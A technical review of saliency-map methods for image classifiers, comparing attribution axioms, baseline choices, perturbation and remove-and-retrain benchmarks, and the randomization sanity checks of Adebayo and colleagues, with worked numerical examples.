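SHAP and integrated gradients can divide that total differently. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two features, x1 and x2, the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). SHAP averages over the two orders in which the features can be switched from their baseline values to their input values. The output rises only when the second feature is switched, so each feature gets 0.5. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, where x1 is the smaller feature, so x1 gets the full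 1. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

The pixels in a 100 by 100 image can be ordered in 10,000! ways, so users of SHAP have to approximate. They also have to decide how to represent an absent feature. Sarpong and Commey distinguish replacing absent features with reference values from averaging over the values that are likely given the features present. The two definitions agree only if the features are independent, so they differ for images, where neighboring pixels depend on each other.

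### The choice of baseline

All three methods explain a difference from a baseline, so a different baseline can give a different map. The effect can be large, as in the two-pixel model f(x1, x2) = ReLU(2x1 − x2 + 0.5), whose output at (1, 1) is 1.5.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Integrated gradients at (1, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | (2, −1) | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 |

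With the black baseline, the scores no longer have to account for the 0.5 that comes from the bias, because the model also returns 0.5 for a black image. This makes completeness relative to a baseline a weaker requirement than it sounds. If the bias were 100, the map would still satisfy completeness while leaving 100 of the output unexplained.

With the other baseline, (0, 2), the second pixel's score is positive, although brightening that pixel lowers the output. The sign is correct relative to this baseline because the pixel is darker than in the baseline, and that raised the output. A viewer who sees only the heatmap can't tell which comparison the sign refers to.

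A black baseline also brings back the problem of the black ball, because a pixel that equals its baseline value always gets a score of 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues reply that some baselines are better than others. They recommend one with an output near zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the model's output for the image. They also want the baseline to contain no signal, because someone could alter a picture of a microscope imperceptibly until the model's output for "elephant" is zero, and a map that used this picture as its baseline would reflect features of the microscope. They accept that an image of random noise contains no more signal than a black one. They prefer black because it may give cleaner pictures of edges, which isn't a reason to think the map is more accurate.

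Shrikumar and colleagues instead suggest choosing the baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they use an empty background, and for DNA they average the scores over several shuffled copies of the sequence. *GANMEX* (2020) applies this idea to pairs of classes by generating an image of the other class as the baseline, which suits questions such as "Why husky and not shih-tzu?"

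Averaging the scores over many baselines has become common. It makes the map less dependent on any single baseline image, but someone still has to choose the set of baselines. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes versions of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT that do this, and *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the averaged scores add up to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines. Averaging the scores for the two baselines in the table gives (1.5, −0.25), which sum to 1.25.

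Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that researchers should report their baseline along with the map. This seems right, and it means the axioms can't determine which map to use. The axioms also conflict with other reasonable requirements. Srinivas and Fleuret proved that a map with one score per pixel can't in general satisfy both completeness and weak dependence on inputs.

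A map can satisfy the axioms without being informative. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) point out that a map giving every pixel the same relevance satisfies conservation and implementation invariance. They argue that researchers have to test a map on an actual model to find out whether it ranks the pixels well.

### Pixel-flipping

The usual test changes the pixels that the map ranks highest and measures how far the output falls. Bach and colleagues had done this with handwritten digits by flipping pixels between black and white. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to color photographs:

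1. Compute the map for the class that the network predicts.
2. Divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank them by relevance.
3. Replace the pixels in the top square with random colors and record the score of the class.
4. Continue down the ranking, keeping the earlier changes, until 100 squares (15.7% of the image) are random.
5. Average the fall in the score over all steps and all images.

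The result is the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σₖ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ⟩

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, L is the number of replacements, the sum runs from k = 0 to L, and the angle brackets denote an average over images. A larger area means the pixels identified by the map mattered more to the output.

On 5,040 images from each of three collections, LRP did best, DeconvNet came second and the gradient came last. On one collection of scenes, the gradient did worse than a random ranking. Some of the researchers had also developed LRP, but they argue that the test doesn't favor it, since LRP's conservation rule isn't used in the test. The test probably puts the gradient at a disadvantage, because replacing whole squares is a large change and the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes. Samek and colleagues make a similar point.

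Later variants of this idea include deletion curves, which plot the model's output as the most relevant pixels are removed, and insertion curves, which plot it as those pixels are added back to an empty or blurred image.

### Remove and retrain

These tests assume that the output falls because the image has lost information. But an image full of random or black squares is unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues warned that the output might fall for that reason alone.

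Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how serious the problem is in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using an ImageNet classifier with an accuracy of 76.68%. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average color, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

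Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), includes this second step. For each saliency method, they computed maps for every training and test image and replaced the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average color. They then trained five new networks from scratch on each altered dataset. The lower the accuracy of the new networks, the better the method had identified informative pixels. They compared the methods with a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which uses the model.

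Hooker and colleagues used a small artificial dataset to show why retraining helps. Only 4 of its 16 features carried information, and they removed the uninformative ones first, which is the worst possible order. This ranking looked good without retraining because accuracy fell quickly, but when they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until they began removing informative features.

On three large image collections, the gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all did worse than the random ranking. SmoothGrad, with 15 noisy copies per image, did no better. Two close relatives of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Integrated gradients failed this test even though it satisfies the axioms, and *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019)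 also found that it did poorly under ROAR.

### What retraining measures

The main weakness of ROAR is that it tests a retrained network, while the map explains the original one. Suppose a network classifies lung scans by a scanner artifact in the corner, and a map correctly highlights the corner. Removing the corner forces the new network to learn from the lesion. If it succeeds, accuracy stays high and the correct map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a good ranking in this way, although they expected accuracy to drop sharply once all the redundant copies were gone. *GANMEX* describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of a dataset.

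ROAR also favors blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing half of each image in a collection of bird photographs, neither of which used a model. A retrained network was right 71% of the time when the missing half was scattered random pixels and 28% of the time when it was one random rectangle. A network can fill in scattered gaps from neighboring pixels, but a rectangle may cover the whole bird.

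They then blurred the maps of various methods before running the test. Blurring doesn't use the model, so it can't add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons for ROAD, a later variant meant to reduce such distortions. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a hint of this, because smoothing its own maps raised their scores to the level of Grad-CAM's.

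This may explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image.

### How consistent are the tests?

Tomsett and colleagues asked whether tests that don't retrain the network agree with each other. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and made maps for its 10,000 test images using four saliency methods: the size of the gradient, gradient times input, SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which is related to LRP. They used an edge detector as a control.

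They scored each map by removing the most relevant pixels first, which should make the output fall quickly if the map is good, and by removing the least relevant first, which should make it fall slowly. They also changed single pixels and calculated the correlation between each pixel's relevance and the resulting fall in the output. They ran every test twice, replacing pixels with the average color and then with random colors.

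The color used to replace removed pixels changed which method scored best. Removing the most relevant pixels first favored gradient times input with the average color and SHAP with random colors. The order of removal mattered even more. Removing the least relevant pixels first reversed the ranking, and the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best. Because the test can give an edge detector a top score, it does not measure agreement with the model.

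Tomsett and colleagues suggest a reason for this. Edge-like maps give low relevance to large areas of flat color, and painting these areas with the average color removes little information. The same maps do badly when the most relevant pixels are painted over first, because the outline of an edge is still visible after it is painted with the average color.

They also used Krippendorff's alpha to check whether each test ranked the methods in the same order from image to image. Alpha is 1 if the order is always the same and 0 if the agreement is no better than chance, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 when the edge detector was excluded. These low values are weaker evidence against the tests than the reversed rankings, because one method might really be better on some images and worse on others. But they do mean that the method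 with the best average score may not give the best map for a particular image.

Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network and one dataset, and they conclude that such tests can be unreliable, not that they always are. They advise using several tests and trying to understand why they differ.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

There are now many more tests. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications with measures for evaluating explanations and sorted the measures into 41 groups. They report that the field still has no standard procedure and no consensus on which measures to use.

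Researchers have become more careful about the details that Tomsett and colleagues varied. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-color and blurred replacements, and Møller and colleagues also use two kinds of replacement. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, warns that results also depend on the size of the removed patches and on whether the test follows the predicted class or the true one. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, treat perturbation scores as complementary evidence rather than a definitive measure of quality. Averaging over replacements makes it less likely that one arbitrary choice determines which method scores best, but it doesn't show that the average measures the right thing.

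Møller and colleagues also optimize maps directly for the insertion and deletion curves. This makes sense if those curves define importance, but a high score on them is then no longer independent evidence that the map is faithful.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, offer the best account so far of why the tests disagree. They prove that three standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They think measurement error isn't the only cause, because the word "faithful" leaves open what a map means, which inputs a test should compare and how to combine many comparisons into one score.

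For example, suppose an explanation of the saturated two-input model's output at (1, 1) names only x1. The output stays at 1 when a test removes x2 and keeps x1, so the explanation looks perfect. But it also stays at 1 when a test removes only x1, which makes x1 look irrelevant. Both results are correct because x1 is sufficient but not necessary for the output.

More careful experiments can't settle which of these two tests to use, so Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice has to depend on what the explanation is for. They apply this to the notices in which American lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit, and find that the legal setting justifies some choices in a bank's proposed procedure but leaves others open. Their framework covers only tests that change the input. Tests that change the model, such as ROAR and the randomization tests, can produce yet another ranking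 of the methods.

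## 2016 to 2018: the failures that prompted the checks

Some defects in a saliency map are visible without knowing which pixels mattered. A map is defective if it barely changes when it explains a different class, or if it changes a lot when the network's computation stays the same. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers found both problems, as well as maps that mostly reproduce the photograph. Some of the mathematical explanations for these failures came later.

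### Maps that redraw the image

The backward pass of guided backpropagation has two inputs, the neuron to explain, which sets where the signal starts, and a record of which ReLUs were on and where the max-pooling maxima were in the forward pass. (DeconvNet uses only the pooling record.) In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) tested which input determines the resulting picture. They ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and kept the record fixed while changing the starting signal from the most active neuron to another neuron chosen at random, then to a random positive mixture of all the neurons. The pictures barely differed, particularly for the deepest layers.

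This undermines the way people had used DeconvNet to describe neurons. Zeiler and Fergus searched for photographs that strongly excite a neuron and applied DeconvNet to them. These photographs are already typical of what the neuron responds to, so a method that only redraws them will seem to describe the neuron, even if the choice of neuron has no effect on the result.

The maps still contained some information about the network. Mahendran and Vedaldi used them, with a segmentation algorithm, to outline the main object in 4,276 photographs. The average overlap with outlines drawn by people was 57% for the gradient, 56% for their version of guided backpropagation and 48% for DeconvNet. Using a fixed blob instead of a map gave 46%. More than half of the object categories were not among the network's classes. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the gradient and guided backpropagation pick out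 whatever object the network detects in the forward pass, regardless of which class neuron the user selects.

Akhtar and Jalwana (2023) argue in *Rethinking interpretation* that this is a general risk for maps of single images. The user supplies the label and hopes for a tidy map of the matching object, so the method may describe an ideal classifier rather than the actual one. They imagine a panda on a chair and a queen on a throne with similar silhouettes. A method could give both images nearly the same map, although the network processes them very differently. This is an argument rather than an experiment, but it is a good reason not to treat a clean outline of the object as a success.

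### Why guided backpropagation recovers the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation can redraw an image using a network that has learned nothing. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The network has one convolutional layer with ReLUs, followed by one fully connected layer that produces the logits.
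- Every weight is an independent random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero.
- The convolutional layer has a large number of filters, N.
- The small patches that the filters look at all have about the same norm (their length as vectors).

Under these conditions, the map for every class is approximately the input image, up to a change of scale.

To see why, take one patch y. Let wᵢ be the i-th filter and vᵢ the weight that connects its response at this patch to the chosen logit. The patch's contribution to the map is

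Σᵢ max(vᵢ, 0) · wᵢ · 1(wᵢ·y > 0)

The last factor comes from the ordinary ReLU, which lets a filter through only if it responded to the patch. The first comes from the backward ReLU, which removes negative signals. With many filters, the sum is close to N times its average, and because vᵢ and wᵢ are independent, that average is the product of two simpler ones. If c is the standard deviation of the weights, they are

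average of max(vᵢ, 0) = c/√(2π)

average of wᵢ · 1(wᵢ·y > 0) = c/√(2π) · y/‖y‖

The first is the same positive number for every class, so the choice of class has no effect. The second points in the direction of the patch, because the filters that respond all have a positive component along y and their perpendicular components cancel. Each patch therefore contributes a scaled copy of itself, and the overlapping copies add up to the image.

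Eight filters are enough for a rough version of this. Suppose the patch is (2, 1) and the filters are (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1), (0, −1) and (1, −1), which point in evenly spaced directions. Only (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, −1) respond. They add up to (3, 1), which points in roughly the same direction as the patch.

The gradient has no backward ReLU, so vᵢ replaces max(vᵢ, 0). The average of vᵢ is zero, and Nie and colleagues show that the gradient map of this random network is approximately noise. DeconvNet also gives noise, because its backward pass doesn't depend on which filters responded, and the average of all the filters is zero. With max-pooling added, DeconvNet starts to redraw the image too. The largest value in a neighborhood usually comes from a filter that responded, so the pooling record largely supplies the missing information.

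The recovery also depends on local connections, where each filter covers only a small patch of the image. Larger patches need more filters. For patches of 3 by 3 pixels in three colors, Nie and colleagues estimate that around a thousand filters keep the error below 0.1. A fully connected unit covers the whole image, so a layer of such units would need far more of them. In their experiments, 64 convolutional filters gave a clearer picture than 70,000 fully connected units, although they had shrunk the image to 64 by 64 pixels for the fully connected units.

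The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, whose weights aren't random, so Nie and colleagues give a less formal argument for them. Filters in the first layer of a trained network tend to detect edges, so patches without edges drop out and the recovery is only partial. They then compare two neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, a common ImageNet classifier, and find that the histograms of their weights are very similar. They infer that all the neurons in that layer have nearly the same map, so it makes no difference how a class combines them. This inference is weak, because two neurons can have the same histogram even when the same weights are attached to different inputs.

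Their measurements support the conclusion better than this argument does. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they computed maps for two randomly chosen logits of VGG-16 and measured the distance between the maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the other two maps stayed almost the same.

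The results for the gradient conflict with those of Mahendran and Vedaldi, who found that the gradient, too, barely changed with the neuron. Nie and colleagues cite them as agreeing that the gradient is sensitive to the class, but their paper reports the opposite. The results may differ because Mahendran and Vedaldi compared pictures by eye. The bright area of a gradient map can stay on the object while individual pixels change, and a pixel-by-pixel distance would detect those changes. The measurements on 10,000 images are probably the better evidence that the gradient depends on the class, but they don't show that a viewer can use that dependence.

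### Maps that ignore the class

Rudin illustrates the same problem as a user would see it, with a photograph of a husky whose saliency map for "transverse flute" is nearly the same as its map for the correct label. Rudin says that such a map explains nothing "except where the network is looking", and that poor explanations make a network harder to troubleshoot. But one photograph can't show how common the problem is or which methods have it.

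*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) measured how much the maps from many methods depend on the class being explained. For 200 images, it compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class using SSIM, a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. The similarity was very close to 1 for one group of methods, including a common version of LRP, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

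They also found a mathematical reason for it. The common version of LRP, the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, divides relevance in proportion to the positive contributions alone. Each layer's shares form a matrix with no negative entries, and the backward pass multiplies these matrices together.

Suppose a network has two neurons in every layer, and the matrix for each layer is

A = [0.7 0.4; 0.3 0.6]

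where the semicolon separates the rows. The columns show where the relevance of each upper neuron goes: the first passes 70% of its relevance to the first lower neuron and 30% to the second. If class A starts with a relevance of (1, 0) and class B with (0, 1), their maps are the first and second columns of the product:

| Number of layers | Map for class A | Map for class B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) |
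| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |

After one layer, the two classes rely on different pixels. After two, the first pixel is more important for both, and after four the maps are almost the same. Each multiplication replaces the columns with weighted averages of the previous columns, so they can only move closer together. In the limit, the product has rank one, so all its columns are multiples of a single vector. The relevance that the last layer sends back can then change only the map's overall strength or sign, not its pattern, even though that layer distinguishes the classes.

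Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices converges to rank one if the sequence of matrices has a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In a simulation with random matrices of the sizes found in VGG-16, the non-negative products converged to within numerical precision after seven multiplications. Convolutional layers can slow convergence because neurons in different parts of the image share few inputs.

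To measure convergence in real networks, they started the backward pass from two random relevance vectors and calculated the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, most of the modified backward passes they tested reached a similarity of at least 0.99. Even in a six-layer network, the median similarity for the positive-only LRP rule was within a millionth of 1.

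Negative entries can prevent this convergence. For example, the columns of [1 −1; 1 1] stay at right angles however often the matrix is multiplied by itself. The gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad avoid convergence because they use the true slopes, including negative ones. So does the basic rule of LRP, which equals gradient times input in ReLU networks. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SHAP avoid it because they don't send modified signals back to the pixels. DeepLIFT is the only modified backward pass in the study that avoids it. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that mixing, DeepLIFT converged as well.

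Using different rules for different layers helps only partly. LRP users often apply the basic rule to the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional ones. In VGG-16, this lets the later layers strengthen or weaken whole areas of the map, but not change which details stand out within an area. In ResNet-50, the maps still converge.

Sixt and colleagues suggest two reasons why few people had noticed the defect. Nobody has a correct map to compare against, so it is easy to blame the network for a strange one. The usual test images also contain a single kind of object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. They add that the defect may do little harm in some applications, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local details are predictive and there is no competing evidence for another class.

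Guided backpropagation doesn't fit the rank-one account, because its backward ReLU is not a multiplication by a fixed matrix. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer one explanation for both guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP. Both methods filter out negative terms on the way back, which pulls the signal at each layer toward that layer's values in the forward pass, so the final map resembles the input. Their version of the recovery theorem requires random weights that favor no direction, but the weights don't have to be normally distributed. In a test on VGG-16, non-normal weights of this kind produced maps about as close to the input as normally distributed weights did, and weights that favored some directions produced maps that were less close.

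Zheng and colleagues also dispute the rank-one account. They say it implies that no change to the top layers can affect the map, but when they removed most of the weights in those layers, the maps lost much of their content. This doesn't clearly refute Sixt and colleagues, because their theorem excludes zero and orthogonal columns, and removing that many weights may well produce them.

They also read the maps more generously, as pictures of the input information that the network uses. In a trained network, for example, the maps keep the edges of a bird and lose the leaves and branches behind it. That may be useful for studying what the network filters out, but it doesn't help explain why the network chose one class over another.

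### Grad-CAM and places the network did not use

Grad-CAM's maps differ between classes, but they can highlight the wrong locations. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) traces this to the step that averages the gradients over each feature map.

Suppose the last convolutional layer has one feature map with two cells, whose values are (1, 3). A final fully connected layer multiplies them by 2 and 0, so the class score is 2 · 1 + 0 · 3 = 2. Grad-CAM averages the slopes 2 and 0 to get 1, then multiplies the feature map by 1. The result is (1, 3), which is brightest at the second cell, even though that cell contributes nothing to the score.

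Their replacement, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own slope before adding up the feature maps:

L = Σₖ (∂y^c/∂Aᵏ) ⊙ Aᵏ

where ⊙ means cell-by-cell multiplication. In the example, this gives (2, 0). If a network ends in a single fully connected layer, the cells of the map always add up to the class score minus the bias. HiResCAM is therefore gradient times input, applied to the last feature maps instead of the pixels.

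How far this counts against Grad-CAM depends on the network. ResNets and some other common designs average each feature map before the final layer, so all the cells in a feature map have the same slope. Averaging the slopes then loses nothing, and the two methods agree. In networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, the methods can differ, but neither has a guarantee.

Draelos and Carin measured how far Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps were from the locations the network used, in two networks that they had modified to end in one fully connected layer without averaging. Grad-CAM's distance was above zero for all 20 kinds of object, and HiResCAM's was always exactly zero. That zero follows from their definition of the locations used, which relies on the same products that HiResCAM calculates, so it is not an experimental finding. The guarantee applies only to cells of the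 last convolutional layer, each of which combines information from a large part of the image.

In a study of human judgments, online workers compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 pairs of an image and a class, without knowing which method had produced which map. For most kinds of object, they more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Someone choosing a method by eye would therefore tend to prefer Grad-CAM, even though it departs further from the network's calculation. This can have consequences in medicine. In one chest scan, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, suggesting that the network had used them to detect a lung abnormality, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

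### Maps that move when the computation does not

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested the opposite problem. They built two networks that do the same computation on differently encoded images. In the first, a neuron in the first layer computes w·x + b. The second network receives x + m, where the shift m is the same for every image, and its bias is b − w·m. Its neuron computes

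w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

The bias cancels the shift, so all later layers receive the same numbers. The outputs and the gradients are identical for every image. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the maps should be identical too, a requirement they call input invariance.

The two-pixel model f(x1, x2) = ReLU(2x1 − x2 + 0.5) shows which methods meet this requirement. Shifting both pixels by −1 makes black −1 instead of 0 and changes the input (1, 1) to (0, 0). Raising the bias by 1, from 0.5 to 1.5, keeps the output at 1.5.

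| Score | Original model at (1, 1) | Shifted model at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | (2, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |

In the shifted model, gradient times input gives both pixels a score of 0, so the bias accounts for the whole output. How the output is divided between the pixels and the bias therefore depends on which color the engineer encodes as zero.

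Kindermans and colleagues ran this test on a network for handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 in one version and from −1 to 0 in the other. The results matched the table. Guided backpropagation passed, and LRP failed because its rule implicitly uses a baseline of zeros.

Integrated gradients fails here only because of its baseline, since zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second. Kindermans and colleagues note that always choosing black avoids this problem, but they show that black is not always safe. When they shifted every image by a checkered pattern, the maps changed with every baseline they tried for integrated gradients, including black. Shifting the baseline by the same pattern would keep the maps unchanged, because only the difference between the input and the baseline enters the formula. To choose a suitable baseline, the user must therefore know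 which image means "nothing" to a particular network.

The same idea can be used to produce a map chosen in advance. For f at (1, 1), shifting the input to (0.5, −3) and changing the bias to −2.5 makes gradient times input return (1, 3). The output is still 1.5, but the second pixel now appears to be the stronger evidence for it, even though brightening that pixel lowers the output. Kindermans and colleagues used a drawing of a cat to construct such a shift for the digit network.

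Passing the test is not strong evidence for a method. Guided backpropagation passes because the shift leaves the later weights and the pattern of active ReLUs unchanged, which is true whether or not its map depends on the class.

### Small changes to the image

A map can also change when the image changes too little for a person to notice. Ghorbani and Abid (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for tiny alterations that keep the predicted label but change the map as much as possible. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, these alterations could produce very different gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT maps.

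*Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) explains the idea by comparison with ordinary adversarial attacks. Those push an image across the boundary between two classes, whereas an attack on the map moves the image along the boundary without crossing it. A model that returns the larger of two pixel values shows how little movement this can take:

| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated gradients from (0, 0) |
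|---|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 1) | 1.01 | (1, 0) | (1.01, 0) |
| (1, 1.01) | 1.01 | (0, 1) | (0, 1.01) |

Changing each pixel by 0.01 leaves the output the same but moves all the relevance from one pixel to the other. Completeness doesn't prevent this, because the integrated gradients scores add up to the output in both rows.

The map is less clearly at fault here than in the constant-shift test, where the two networks do exactly the same computation on every image. Ghorbani and Abid keep only the label the same, and the network may reach it differently for the altered image. The maps in the table correctly describe a function whose slopes change abruptly, and a map that never changed would be wrong about those slopes. Smilkov and colleagues had already seen such changes in real networks after small random changes to the input.

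Fragility is still a practical problem for people who use the maps. A doctor who sees the map for one scan will probably take it to explain why the network flags similar scans, but a map that changes completely after an invisible alteration to the scan can't support that conclusion. Fragility also lets anyone who can alter the image hide what the network relies on without changing its answer.

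## 2018: the model and label randomization tests

Experiments designed for one method or family of methods revealed most of the failures in the previous section. Adebayo and colleagues wanted tests that anyone could run on any explanation function without knowing the correct map. Both tests keep the image fixed and change the network. The model parameter randomization test replaces trained weights with random numbers, and the data randomization test retrains the same architecture on shuffled labels. If the map for an image stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned.

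### What an invariance rules out

An invariance of a saliency method is a change to the model or its training data that leaves the maps the same. Every method has some. For example, the gradient map stays the same when someone adds a constant to the logit, and an edge detector's output stays the same however the model changes. Some invariances are desirable. Kindermans and colleagues shifted every image, adjusted the bias to compensate, and required the maps to stay the same. An invariance counts against a method only if the task requires the map to respond to that change.

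If a network f has a fault, a network f′ doesn't, and E(f, x) = E(f′, x) for every image x, nobody can find the fault from the maps. Adebayo and colleagues give a similar example for training data. If someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, retrains the network and gets the same map, the map didn't explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

This argument is conclusive when the two maps are identical. In experiments they are usually only similar, and similar maps can still differ in ways that a program or a patient viewer could detect. Whether a method passes therefore depends on how one measures similarity, and Adebayo and colleagues set no numerical threshold for passing. Much of the disagreement about their results comes from this.

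Passing the tests is also weak evidence that a map is right. A random number generator would pass because it would produce a new map every time. Sarpong and Commey describe both tests as necessary but not sufficient, and Adebayo and colleagues present them as checks to run before using a method.

### Randomizing the weights

For the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map. It is harder to predict what happens in a deep network, where a map may depend on some layers and ignore others. The main version of the test, cascading randomization, works down from the output:

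1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the logits, with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, keeping the earlier changes, and compute the map again.
4. Continue until no trained weights are left, comparing each new map with the original.

The other version, independent randomization, randomizes the weights of one layer at a time and leaves the other layers trained. It shows how much the map depends on each layer, whereas a late stage of the cascade combines the effects of randomizing many layers.

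After the first stage of the cascade, the lower layers still detect what they learned to detect, but the logits combine those detections with random weights. A map that stays the same after this stage can't explain why the network preferred one class to another. It might still show what the lower layers respond to, and Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) later argued in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that, for this reason, even a faithful map should remain somewhat similar to the original.

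For ImageNet photographs, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a classifier whose top five guesses include the right answer 93.9% of the time. They randomized it in 17 stages. Each stage replaced all the filter weights and biases in one block of the network, along with the variables that rescale signals between layers.

The tests also used two small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. A convolutional network with two convolutional layers reached 99.2% accuracy on MNIST test images. A multilayer perceptron, a network with only fully connected layers, reached 98.7%. The random weights came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, with extreme values cut off. Uniformly distributed weights gave the same results.

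### Shuffling the labels

A large enough network can memorize labels that have nothing to do with the images. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and trained each small network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. These networks did no better than guessing on test images. Adebayo and colleagues then computed maps for the same test images with each network and with its counterpart trained on the true labels.

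The network in this test is trained, so it has learned something, but not how images relate to their true labels. A method that gives the same map for this network and for one trained on the true labels is therefore no use for studying that relationship.

An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues pointed out a weakness in the test. The features that help a network classify an image may also help it memorize the image. To remember that one particular "0" has the label 7, a network has to recognize that image, probably by its strokes. A map that marks the strokes could then be correct for both networks. The reviewer still expected some difference between the maps, which seems reasonable, but an unchanged map is weaker evidence here than when the weights are random.

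### Measuring the similarity of two maps

Adebayo and colleagues rescaled the maps and then compared them by eye and with four measures:

- Signed rank correlation: rank the pixels in each map from the most negative score to the most positive, and correlate the two rankings (Spearman's correlation).
- Unsigned rank correlation: do the same after taking absolute values.
- SSIM: compare the maps patch by patch, here with patches of 5 by 5 pixels.
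- Histograms of gradients: record the directions in which brightness changes in each cell of 16 by 16 pixels, and correlate the two records. ("Gradient" here means a change of brightness across the picture, not the slope of a logit.)

They used the last two only for ImageNet, because they consider them better suited to natural images.

Signed and unsigned rank correlation can give opposite results. In the maps (2, −1) and (−2, 1), different pixels support the output, so the signed correlation is −1. The absolute values are the same, so the unsigned correlation is 1.

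SSIM has a less obvious peculiarity. For two patches A and B at the same position, with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, Binder and colleagues give the formula as

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants that depend on the range of possible values. Suppose both patches have a mean of zero, so that the first factor is 1, and suppose their patterns are unrelated, so that σ_AB is zero. If the variances are large compared with C₂, the SSIM is close to 0, as it should be. But if each variance is only a tenth of C₂, the SSIM is 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Two nearly flat patches therefore count as similar even if what little pattern they have is unrelated.

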